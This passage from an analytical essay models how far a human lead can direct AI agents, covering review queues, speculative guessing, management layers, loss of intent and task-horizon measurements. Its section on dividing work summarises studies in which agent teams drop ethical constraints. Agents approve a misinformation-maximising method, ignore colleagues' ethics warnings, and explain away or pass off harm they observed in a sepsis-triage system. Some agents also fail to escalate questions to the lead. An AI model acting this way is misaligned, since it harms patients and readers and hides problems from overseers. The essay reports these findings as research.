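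Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for any amount of variation:

wait before review = load / (1 − load) × (1 + v)/2 × average review time

Here v is the variance of the review times divided by the square of their average. The figures above assume v = 1. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, v would be 0, and the delay at 90% load would fall from 50 minutes to 27.5. If most reviews were quick and a few very long, so that v was 4, the delay would rise to about two hours.

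AI can increase this variation. Suppose an employee receives 4.8 tasks an hour and does each by hand in an average of 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. A task waits an average of 25 minutes before the employee starts on it. With AI drafts, the employee reviews each task in 4 minutes, but misses an error in one task out of 20 and later spends 100 minutes repairing it. The average human time per task falls to 9 minutes, but the average wait rises to 79 minutes because other tasks have to wait during the repairs.

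Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a reviewer who wants to minimize total costs should check fewer outputs when the queue is long, since every minute of checking delays everything else. More errors may then go uncaught and need repair later. These results come from a mathematical model and don't show how often this happens in real companies.

These formulas assume that results keep arriving no matter how many are already waiting, as they might if all of a company's agents sent their results to one expert. But a lead's own agents stop while they wait for review, so the queue can't grow longer than the number of agents. The next table again uses agents that run for 25 minutes and need 5 minutes of review, but both times vary at random around those averages.

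| Agents | Share of time the lead is busy | Reviews per hour | Average time from result to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 2.0 | 5 min |
| 4 | 60% | 7.2 | 8 min |
| 6 | 81% | 9.7 | 12 min |
| 10 | 98% | 11.8 | 26 min |
| 20 | 100% | 12.0 | 75 min |

Six agents no longer fill the lead's time, because sometimes all of them are running, which leaves nothing to review, and sometimes several finish together. Ten agents nearly fill it. Adding another ten would yield only 0.2 more reviews an hour and almost triple the delay. Each agent would then spend three-quarters of its time waiting, nearly as much as the agents in interactive sessions at Anthropic.

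Ronacher, a programmer, suggests limiting how much work comes in when it arrives faster than people can review it. He gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes proposed code changes unless they come from trusted people. Similarly, a lead could start a new agent only after reviewing a finished agent's work.

### Asking before the answer is needed

Agents can also spend less time waiting by asking questions early. Suppose an agent has 25 minutes of work that doesn't depend on the lead's answer, and the lead takes 20 minutes to reply. The agent loses no time if it asks before starting this work, but waits 20 minutes if it asks afterward.

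The drawback of asking is that the agent might have found the answer by itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model agents that can search old records, ask a person, or continue with other work. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the chance falls to 21% for the second search and 14% for the third. An agent can also ask, keep searching while it waits, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

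Wang and colleagues show that no rule that evaluates each agent separately can always choose the best question for the person to answer next, because answering one question delays the others. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, it reduced the combined penalty for delays, searches and interruptions by an average of 18% to 31% compared with three common rules. The method needs good estimates of how likely each search is to succeed, which a firm may not have.

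Agents also have to recognize when they need to ask. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.4 on office software. Both did worst on tasks with unclear goals, where they usually committed to their first guess instead of asking the user for the information they needed. Newer models may do better.

### Proceeding on a guess

A deliberate guess can save time if the agent tells the lead about it and can undo the work that follows. Suppose the lead takes W minutes to answer, and the agent guesses correctly with probability p. A correct guess saves up to W minutes. A wrong one costs R minutes of cleaning up before the agent can start again. On average, guessing saves time if

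p × W > (1 − p) × R

which is the same as p > R/(W + R). If the lead takes 60 minutes to answer and cleaning up takes 30, the agent should guess whenever it has more than a one in three chance of being right. If cleaning up takes three hours, it needs a chance of more than three in four.

Computer scientists use the same technique to keep programs from waiting for slow tools. *SpecHop* (2026) applies it to agents that search for information in several steps, and finds that the gain depends on how often the guesses are right, how quickly the system can make them, and how much of the time it would otherwise spend waiting. In tests of *LazyAgent* (2026), guessing ahead reduced waiting by 11% to 22% at no extra cost when every guess was useful. When some guesses failed, it reduced waiting by 8% to 20% but raised running costs by 8% to 25%. A person's decisions may be harder to predict than a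 tool's output.

An agent can't safely act on a guess when the action is irreversible. *Speculative Actions* (2025) gives deleting records and placing orders as examples, and recommends guessing only where the system can restore the earlier state or repair the damage. The agent on the invoicing project could act on a guess to merge customer records in a copy of the database, but not to send invoices.

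Wrong guesses can also use up the lead's time. Suppose a review normally takes 5 minutes, the agent guesses correctly 70% of the time, and the lead spends an extra 10 minutes sorting out each wrong guess. The average review then takes 8 minutes, so the lead can do 7.5 an hour instead of 12. A single project might still finish sooner, but the lead would complete fewer projects overall.

The risk grows when an agent makes several guesses in a row. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that three in a row are all right is only 51%. If machine time is cheap, the agent could instead prepare for every possible answer. This works only for a few questions at a time, because ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. The lead still has to answer the questions.

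### Decisions that depend on one another

None of these methods helps when the lead has to answer one question before anyone knows what the next one will be. If a project has k such decisions in a row,

minimum time = k × human response time

The invoicing project's minimum of 4 hours holds only if the lead starts each of the sixteen reviews immediately. If the lead is running many other agents and takes an average of 50 minutes to respond, the minimum is more than 13 hours. If the lead responds in one batch a day, the project takes about 16 days. Batching and running many agents at once can therefore help the lead finish more projects but make each one slower.

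An agent's correct guess can shorten the chain, but only because the agent makes the decision and the lead confirms it later. The agent has little to base a guess on when the lead has to see a draft before knowing what customers need.

Adding agents doesn't shorten a chain of dependent tasks either. Long and colleagues give an example of five coding tasks, two of which have to wait, one because it changes the same file as another task and the other because it tests a feature that an agent has yet to write. The work takes two rounds with either three or four agents. Planning helps by showing which tasks can run at the same time.

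A firm can find out how much of its work forms chains by recording which earlier answers each decision relied on. Suppose the record shows that the sixteen decisions in the invoicing project form four separate chains of four. Four leads could then make them in 1 hour instead of 4 hours.

Such records can exaggerate dependence, because a team may take questions one at a time out of habit. The firm could check for this by counting how often the lead's answer changed what the agent did next. If the lead accepted the agent's proposal 19 times out of 20, the agent could usually have gone ahead without waiting.

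The firm could get clearer evidence by delaying every answer by an hour on a few randomly chosen projects and measuring how much later they finish. A project with sixteen decisions in a single chain would finish about 16 hours later, one with four chains of four about 4 hours later, and one with sixteen independent decisions about an hour later. The firm could not detect this difference by counting the agents running at once, because a lead can keep ten agents busy on ten projects that are each a single chain.

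## Can human direction be passed down through layers, as in firms?

A lead who can't direct any more agents could put managers in between, either people or other agents. In large firms, a chief executive directs a few managers, each of whom directs a few others, so one person's decisions can steer the work of thousands. How much AI work a lead can direct this way depends on the span of control, which is the number of subordinates one manager directs, and on how much of the lead's intent each layer passes on.

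### How many subordinates one manager can direct

In 1933 V. A. Graicunas, a management consultant in Paris, tried to prove that managers should have few subordinates. In a paper that Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937) reprinted in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, he counted the relationships a manager has to keep in mind. If Tom manages Dick and Harry, he deals with each of them alone (two relationships) and with each in the other's presence (two more). He also has to allow for how Dick behaves toward Harry and Harry toward Dick, which makes six. With n subordinates, the total is

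n(2^(n−1) + n − 1)

By Graicunas's count, a fifth subordinate raises the number of relationships a manager has to deal with from 44 to 100, and a sixth raises it to 222. He advised a maximum of five subordinates and "most probably, only four".

This advice depends not only on the formula but also on Graicunas's assumption that a manager can watch at most 12 relationships between subordinates and 28 with groups of them, exactly the numbers for four subordinates. Graicunas also gave every possible group the same weight, although a manager of twelve people would never meet most of the 4,083 groups they could form.

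His exception for work that doesn't interlock is more useful. A British general in the First World War had six direct subordinates, but three of them commanded infantry brigades that had no regular dealings with one another. Similarly, ten agents on ten separate projects are easier to direct than ten agents changing the same database.

Later researchers found no best number of subordinates per manager. Meier and Bohte (2003) write in *Span of Control and Public Organizations* that Herbert Simon attacked such management rules in 1946 as ambiguous and contradictory. Joan Woodward found that chief executives in British industrial firms had a median of six subordinates, while supervisors in mass production had an average of 50 and as many as 90. Even among 678 Texas school districts, which all do the same kind of work, Meier and Bohte found from 3 to about 30 teachers per administrator. Gulick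 had expected the span to depend on how varied the work is, how stable the organization is and how far apart people work.

In Gallup's *Span of Control*, Harter reports that American managers had an average of 12.1 subordinates in 2025. A few very large teams pull up that average, and the median was five or six, close to what Graicunas advised. But managers spend a median of 40% of their time on work other than managing, so the median number of subordinates doesn't show how many people they could direct if they did nothing else.

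Small changes in how many people each supervisor directs have large effects on the number of supervisors needed. In Meier and Bohte's example, an organization with 600 production workers needs 202 supervisors in five layers if each directs four people. If each directs five, it needs 150 supervisors in four layers.

### Passing up only the exceptions

Graicunas counted relationships, but a manager's time depends on how often subordinates need help. In 2000 the economist Luis Garicano built a model of firms around this idea. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) extends the model to AI.

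In the model, workers meet problems of varying difficulty. They solve the ones they can and pass the rest up to a manager who knows more. Let F be the share of problems that workers solve themselves, and let h be the manager's time per question, as a fraction of the time a worker spends on one problem. While each of n workers handles one problem, the manager receives n(1 − F) questions, which take h × n × (1 − F) of the manager's time. The manager is fully busy when this equals 1, so

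span = 1 / (h(1 − F))

Suppose an agent's task takes 25 minutes and a question takes 5 minutes of the lead's time, so h = 0.2. If every task needs the lead, the span is 5. (The fan-out formula gave six because it assumed that each agent stops while the lead deals with it.) If agents refer 10% of tasks to the lead, the span rises to 50, and at 1% to 500. An organization with 600 agents would need 150 human supervisors across all layers in the first case, 13 in the second and 3 in the third.

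| Share of tasks passed up | Span with 25-minute tasks | Span with agents ten times faster | Tasks covered per hour of the lead's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 120 |
| 1% | 500 | 50 | 1,200 |

Faster agents reduce the span, as they did the fan-out, but the lead still covers the same number of tasks per hour. That number depends only on how long each question takes and how many questions agents ask per task.

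Referring fewer decisions to the lead can also shorten a single project. If agents could settle 14 of the 16 decisions in the invoicing project, the lead's time would fall from 4 hours to 30 minutes, and the maximum speedup would rise from 10 times to 80 times.

### What Ide and Talamàs add about AI

Ide and Talamàs assume that every AI agent has the same knowledge, and compare two kinds of AI. Autonomous agents can both do the work and give advice, while the other kind, like Karnofsky's tools, can only advise people. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, which mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people because they can leave routine work to agents and spend their own time on the hard cases. AI that only advises mainly benefits the least knowledgeable, because it helps them without competing for their work. A rule that kept AI in an advisory role would therefore reduce total output,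 but would shift the gains toward the least knowledgeable people.

In the main version of the model, human time is scarce because there are more agents than people can work with. The remaining agents work alone instead of waiting for people, and they produce nothing from the problems they can't solve. Human time therefore limits how much AI work gets human help, but not the total amount of AI work, which depends on the supply of computing power.

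A larger span also doesn't mean that the person contributes more. Suppose agents solve 90% of their tasks, and an expert can solve four out of five of the rest. With 50 agents, the expert receives five questions for every 50 tasks and solves four of them. If better agents solve 99%, the expert can cover 500 agents, but still solves only four problems, now out of every 500 tasks. The expert's share of the finished work falls from 8% to 0.8%. This matters little in the model, where an unsolved problem loses only the output it would have produced. In a real firm, one of those four problems might be a payment to the wrong company, which could do more damage than the loss of one task's output.

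### Adding a layer of managers

With several layers, the share of tasks that reaches the lead is the product of the shares that each layer passes up. Suppose agents handle 1,000 tasks a day and send up questions about 100 of them. If each question takes the lead 5 minutes to answer, all 100 would take more than 8 hours. If a middle layer of managers can settle 90 of them, the lead gets only 10, which take 50 minutes.

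However, no firm in Ide and Talamàs's model uses AI for both workers and managers. An AI manager with the same knowledge as an AI worker can't solve anything the worker couldn't, so all 100 questions would still reach the lead, but later.

Real agents can differ even if they run on the same model. A manager agent might have access to customer contracts that the others can't see, or more computing time for each question. The firm could also use a cheap model for routine work and a better one for exceptions. An AI manager can help when a worker lacks information or computing time. It helps much less when the worker needs to know what the lead wants, unless the lead has already written that down.

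Extra layers also take time, particularly if the managers are busy humans. *Delay Cost, Knowledge Hierarchy, and Wages* (Chen and Suen, 2015) shows in a model that when delay becomes more costly, the best organization has fewer layers and wider spans, and employees at each level solve harder problems. For a firm in a hurry, this suggests giving the agents at the bottom more knowledge and authority before adding managers above them.

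Economists have begun to test such models on human firms. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg (2014), in *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, reviewed the early studies and found that they supported many of the main predictions. But those studies were of people, whose knowledge differs between layers because firms hire and train them that way.

### What gets lost between layers

In Garicano's model, a manager either knows the answer or doesn't, and nobody misunderstands the answer. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, thought misunderstanding was what limits the size of firms. He let a stand for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If each hand-off between layers loses the same share, then after k hand-offs

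intent that survives = a^k

If each layer keeps 90% of the intent it receives, 59% of the lead's intent (0.9^5) remains after five layers. At 99% per layer, 95% would remain.

*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) revisits this argument and quotes Williamson's evidence from the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Bartlett had people copy a drawing of an owl, each working from the previous person's copy. After eighteen copies, it was recognizably a cat. People who passed on stories in the same way changed names, numbers and even conclusions, while believing they had kept everything important.

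Williamson argued that information also gets worse on its way up, because a manager with more to oversee has to accept less detail about each part. The lead may then give a poor instruction and receive a report that doesn't show the instruction's effects. He expected these losses even when everyone in the firm shares the same goals.

A firm can reduce the number of hand-offs by giving each manager more subordinates, but managers then have less time for each one. Suppose a lead wants to direct 10,000 agents. If each manager directs 10 subordinates, instructions pass through four hand-offs, and if each hand-off preserves 90% of the intent, 66% survives. If each manager directs 100, there are only two hand-offs. Overall, 72% of the intent then survives if each hand-off preserves 85%, but only 56% survives if each preserves 75%.

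The formula assumes that later layers never repair earlier mistakes. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn defend this assumption on the grounds that a garbled instruction is unlikely to become correct again further down. The assumption is reasonable when each person hears only the previous person's version. But every agent in a firm can read the lead's original text, and a computer can copy it any number of times without changing a word. If intent still gets lost between agents, bad copying is probably not the main cause.

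A percentage can also be misleading, because an agent might follow 39 of the lead's 40 instructions but ignore the one about never charging a customer twice.

### How dividing the work loses constraints

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks that set business goals against ethical ones. Teams using Opus 4.1 did better on the business goals and worse on the ethical ones, probably in part because of how managers divided the work. When a manager agent split up a job, constraints that it didn't write into the smaller tasks tended to be lost. Agents with narrow tasks, such as financial projections, contributed to harmful proposals without considering the harm, while a single agent saw the whole problem.

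Warnings also failed to spread among agents. In simulated consulting firms, some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the messages and then stopped writing to them. In a software team, one agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked another to approve it. The second agent approved it, although it had written a more balanced method itself.

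Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consulting teams and found that a team's structure, size and roles did not strongly affect the gap. With Opus 4.5, a newer model, the gap nearly disappeared on the consulting tasks and on one of the two software tasks, but not on the other. Two OpenAI models showed no comparable gap, although one had low ethics scores even when it worked alone.

### Who is responsible for the whole

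In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) followed this up by testing possible remedies on five Claude models. In one task, agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27 people. That would bring the average to at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents couldn't meet both goals and had to choose a balance.

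In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a project manager agent divided it among eight coding agents. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. With two of the older models, the difference was 5 points or less. But on a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't predict how a team of agents will behave from how well the same model behaves alone.

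The researchers attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished system on real data, and so less likely to see that it missed sick patients. Those that did see this were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or say that another agent should fix it. The researchers observed whether any agent tested the system, noticed harm and tried to fix it. These behaviors statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task. Because the researchers didn't control the behaviors, the percentages don't prove what caused the gap.

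The table shows how much safer each arrangement was than an ordinary team, averaged over the five models. The scores are the share of sepsis cases caught and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis task (percentage points) | News task (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
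| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with both a safety lead and a document | +31.8 | +8.5 |

The most reliable remedy was to combine a safety lead with a safety document, though on the news task this recovered only about two-thirds of the difference. The safety lead was a coding agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change anyone's code. The safety document stated the system's safety requirements, and the project manager wrote it before dividing the work and gave it to every coder. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

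The effective remedies give at least one agent a view of the whole job, which dividing the work had taken away. They also suggest that the lead's time would be well spent writing a single document for every agent to read, or at least correcting the manager agent's draft. Each agent would then get the information directly instead of after as many as five retellings.

The study has an important limitation as a test of human direction, because the agents couldn't consult whoever set their two goals. The goals conflicted, and in a real hospital the agents should have asked which one mattered more. The experiment shows which balance agents choose when left alone, and Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the right one. It doesn't show whether a team would recognize that it should leave the choice to whoever set the goals.

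### Knowing when to ask

Workers in Garicano's model always know when they can't solve a problem, but agents may not. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tasks need the lead, and the agents recognize only 70 of these. The other 30 go out with mistakes. Because the lead now receives fewer questions, the span given by the formula rises from 50 to 71. A wide span can therefore mean that agents are failing to ask for help, and a firm that rewards managers for wide spans may encourage this failure.

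Telling agents to report problems doesn't solve this by itself. In one version of the sepsis experiment, every coder had to pass safety concerns to the project manager, who would decide what to do, but this didn't close the gap. One probable reason is that agents can report only what they notice, and in ordinary teams an agent observed harm in only about 27% of runs (7% on the news task).

Serious questions can also be lost on the way up, because every manager applies an escalation rule, which is a filter of the kind Simon recommended. If each of five AI managers in a chain forwards 90% of the serious questions it receives, 59% reach the lead, the same share as survives on the way down. Letting any agent contact the lead directly would avoid this loss, but the lead would also receive all the false alarms that managers would have stopped.

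### When every layer makes the same mistake

Several managers could catch more errors than one if they tend to miss different errors. Suppose each AI manager misses 20% of errors. If their mistakes are independent, three managers in a row miss only 0.8%. But if half of the errors each one misses are ones that every copy of the model would miss, three managers miss about 10%, and adding more managers barely lowers that rate.

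Copies of one model have the same training, so they probably share more blind spots than human managers do, although managers share some too, especially if they trained at the same firm. Giving the copies different instructions and information could make their mistakes less alike. Srinivasan and colleagues ran every agent in a team on the same model, so their results can't show whether a team of different models would have caught more mistakes.

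Their consulting tasks did include a direct comparison of flat and layered teams. The flat teams had eleven agents working together. The layered teams had twelve, with a partner delegating through four managers. Neither structure was clearly better. When the instructions to teams running on Opus 4.7 emphasized business goals, the layered teams scored 0.95 points below a single agent on a seven-point ethics scale, and the flat teams scored 0.81 points below. But in the four scenarios with complete data, the layered teams did better than the flat ones. One extra layer is also too few to show whether losses compound as Williamson assumed.

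### Testing how much intent survives

Researchers could measure this by giving the same job to organizations with different numbers of management layers. The lead's brief might contain 40 requirements that a person or program can check in the finished work. Some should apply to the whole job, such as never sending a customer two invoices for one order, because those are the easiest to lose when a manager divides the work. The results might follow one of these patterns.

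| Hand-offs | Same loss at every layer | Loss only when the work is first divided | Later layers repair some mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 90% | 93% |
| 3 | 73% | 90% | 95% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 96% |

In the first pattern, a firm would have to keep its hierarchy shallow, and the lead could direct more work only if managers took on more direct reports. In the other two patterns, the firm could add layers of AI without losing more of the lead's intent. The researchers should report which requirements failed as well as how many.

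The brief should also leave out 20 decisions that only the lead can make. The researchers would count how many of these the agents bring to the lead, how many they settle themselves, and how many unnecessary questions they ask. They would also record how much time the lead spends answering, because agents could preserve the lead's intent by asking about everything, which would save the lead no time.

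Repeating the test with the original brief attached to every task would show how much of the loss comes from managers' summaries. Repeating it with a different model in the middle layers would show how much comes from models overlooking the same things. If the same requirements are still unmet after both changes, the problem is probably how the managers divide the work, and the lead may have to divide it personally.

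## Do longer delegated tasks yield more work per human decision?

A lead who has to divide the work personally can still divide it into fewer, larger tasks. Suppose the lead of the invoicing project sets eight tasks instead of sixteen, each twice as long, and still spends 15 minutes on each. Human time falls from 4 hours to 2, and the limit on the speedup rises from 10 to 20. This saves time only if the agent can finish the longer tasks and the lead needs less than twice as long to explain and review each one.

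### How METR measures task length

An AI's task horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates it. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks averages the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds the length at which that chance is 50% or 80%.

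*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. Models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). The length of these tasks has been doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

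The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, because few of METR's tasks at the time were long enough to test it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would turn a 40-hour horizon into 17 or 92 hours.

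Making a task ten times longer also adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that difficulty rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, length hardly affects difficulty. If that also holds for the pieces of a single job, a lead gains little reliability by cutting a half-hour task into smaller ones.

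METR's tasks are less messy than most work. Each is self-contained and comes with clear instructions, and a program can usually check whether the agent succeeded. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. The human times also come from newcomers, so the lead, who knows the invoicing software, might finish a "2-hour" task in less time.

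The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research organization Epoch AI gave six models some of its own work, and none met its standard for employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). A lead can't assume that a week-long horizon in software applies to choosing which software to build.

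### Why a 50% horizon is not a safe interval between reviews

An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours fails about half of the tasks that take a person 40 hours. A lead who reviewed such a task only at the end would have an even chance of getting a failed result, and the failure might not be obvious.

Leads who want better odds of success have to set much shorter tasks. The table gives two estimates of how much shorter. The first assumes that each hour of work carries the same risk of failure. The second uses a curve like METR's, with an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, roughly the ratio in the 2025 paper.

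| Chance of success the lead wants | Task length, constant risk per hour | Task length, curve like METR's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 h | 40 h |
| 80% | 13 h | 8 h |
| 90% | 6 h | 3 h |
| 99% | 35 min | 12 min |

The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It expects them to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons. If so, the lead's 12 minutes would become 2 hours in a year.

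A model's reliability also varies widely between tasks of similar length, which a single horizon figure doesn't show. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A lead who knew which tasks were in the first third could delegate them with little review. With a new kind of task, the lead has to check the work to learn whether the model can do it reliably.

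A horizon doesn't measure how long an agent can run, either. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in one working day. One decision can also cover far more hours of work than the horizon. METR would count 1,000 one-hour math problems as one-hour tasks, because many people or agents could do them separately. But a lead could assign all 1,000 in one sentence, or tell an agent in one instruction to convert the dates in thousands of the firm's files.

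### How far apart checkpoints can be

Long tasks fail more often partly because they have more steps at which something can go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of what happened before. The chance that k steps in a row all succeed is p^k. If the lead wants each stretch of work between checkpoints to succeed with probability R, the longest stretch is given by

p^k = R, so k = log R / log p

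Liang uses this formula and rounds the result down to a whole number of steps. The table also shows how many checkpoints a job of 10,000 steps would need.

| Success per step (p) | Steps between checkpoints, R = 0.8 | Checkpoints in 10,000 steps, R = 0.8 | Steps between checkpoints, R = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 5,000 | less than 1 |
| 0.99 | 22 | 455 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 223 | 45 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 2,231 | 5 | 100 |

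An agent that makes a tenth as many mistakes, for example because p rises from 0.99 to 0.999, can work about ten times as long, because k is close to 0.22/(1 − p) when R is 0.8 and mistakes are rare.

Liang instead concludes that checkpoint frequency "decreases only logarithmically with capability", because each extra nine of reliability takes about the same engineering effort. But if so, checkpoints decrease exponentially as effort increases, and three equal amounts of effort reduce those in the table from 5,000 to 5. They decrease even faster in Liang's other model of accumulating errors, where an agent drifts away from what the person wants by small random amounts. The safe interval in that model is inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so reducing the error to a tenth would allow an interval a hundred times as long.

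Liang is right that, with a given agent, a job with twice as many steps needs twice as many checkpoints. With better agents, the number of checkpoints depends on whether jobs grow faster than reliability improves. If jobs become ten times as long each time the failure rate per step falls tenfold, for example from 1% to 0.1%, the number stays the same. METR's recent trend would correspond to roughly one such tenfold fall a year if steps failed independently.

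Longer delegated tasks often don't yield more work per human decision. An agent that misunderstands what counts as a duplicate customer will probably merge the wrong records at every step, while one that understands may finish the whole job without a mistake. Agents can also repair some of their own mistakes. If an agent catches nine out of ten before the next checkpoint, only a tenth remain, as if its reliability had risen from 99% to 99.9%, even if it makes as many mistakes as before.

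The formula also assumes that the lead catches every mistake at each checkpoint. With R = 0.8 and 45 stretches, about nine stretches will contain at least one mistake. Raising R to 0.99 would make such stretches rarer, but checkpoints would be about 22 times as frequent.

### The same model at 2, 3.5 and 19 hours

How much an agent can finish also depends on how much help it gets. In its January *Economic Index*, Anthropic (2026) examined conversations from November 2025, most of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's tests gave that model a 50% horizon of about 2 hours. In Anthropic's data, the 50% horizon was about 3.5 hours when customers, mostly businesses, used the model through the API, which lets other software send it requests. It was about 19 hours in Claude's chat application.

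Anthropic gives two explanations for the difference. In conversations, people can break a complex job into smaller steps and correct the model as it goes. People also tend to bring the model tasks they expect it to manage, whereas METR sets every model the same tasks. The methods also differ in that Claude itself estimated how long a person would have taken and judged whether the work succeeded.

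The 19 hours therefore measure what a person and a model can finish together. If a 19-hour job takes ten messages from the person, each message covers an average of 1.9 hours of work, about the same as METR's figure for the model on its own. The person has completed a much larger job but has not gotten more work per decision.

Even on tasks that people chose themselves, failures eliminated much of the estimated benefit. Anthropic had estimated from the time saved on each task that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. Accounting for failed tasks lowered the estimate to 1.2 points based on chat use and 1.0 based on API use.

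### What people decide in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to counting decisions. It covers about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model identified the important decisions in each session and classified each one as made by the person or by Claude. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

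A typical session had about four turns, in each of which a person wrote a prompt and Claude then worked on it. Claude took about ten actions per prompt on average, and sometimes more than 100. It took about eight when people made most of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions. Sessions where Claude did most of the planning therefore had about twice as much work per prompt, but people also decided less of what to do in those sessions.

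People who knew more about the subject got more from each prompt.

| Person's expertise in the task | Actions per prompt | Words of output per prompt | Time to read the output at 250 words a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5 | 600 | 2.4 min |
| Expert | 12 | 3,200 | 12.8 min |

Sessions also succeeded more often when the person had more expertise. Among sessions of the same kind and value, 15% of those with novices ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% of those with people of intermediate skill or better. Programming experience mattered less than subject knowledge. An accountant who had never used the programming language but knew exactly which rules a script had to enforce counted as an expert.

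This suggests that a firm could raise its output per decision by giving the lead's job to someone who knows invoicing well, without waiting for a better agent. But the effect may be smaller than the table implies. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the person's occupation and the model, each of the four steps from novice to expert added 9% to the actions and 13% to the output, or 41% and 63% over all four steps. A model also rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a smooth session may have made the person look more expert.

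Output grew faster than the number of actions, even after these adjustments. In the unadjusted figures, an expert who read all the output would spend over five times as long reading as a novice, for 2.4 times as many actions. Experts can probably tell which parts to skip, but that saving comes from their judgment rather than from the length of the task alone.

Anthropic also tracked how long Claude Code runs and how often people approve its actions automatically. Longer runs and more automatic approval, like shorter reviews, can be a sign of better agents or of less attentive people.

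### What a longer task costs the lead

Longer tasks require the lead to decide more in advance. With short tasks, the lead can decide what to do about duplicate customers when the agent finds some. Before a task that covers the whole database, the lead has to write rules for duplicates, missing addresses and invoices in foreign currencies, including some rules that the agent will never need. If the lead leaves out a rule that the agent needs, the agent has to stop and ask, or guess.

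Longer tasks also delay the discovery of mistakes. Suppose an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and must redo everything from its first mistake onward. With a checkpoint every 22 steps, it wastes about 2.4 steps on average between checkpoints, or 11% of its work. With a checkpoint every 88 steps, it wastes about 30, or 34%. The wasted machine time may be cheap, but the project still finishes later, and the lead has more work to search through to find the original mistake.

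The best interval balances this waste against the time that reviews take. Let c be the time per review and w the time lost for each wasted step. If mistakes are rare, a stretch of k steps wastes a share of about (1 − p)k/2 of them, so the total cost per step is roughly

c/k + w(1 − p)k/2

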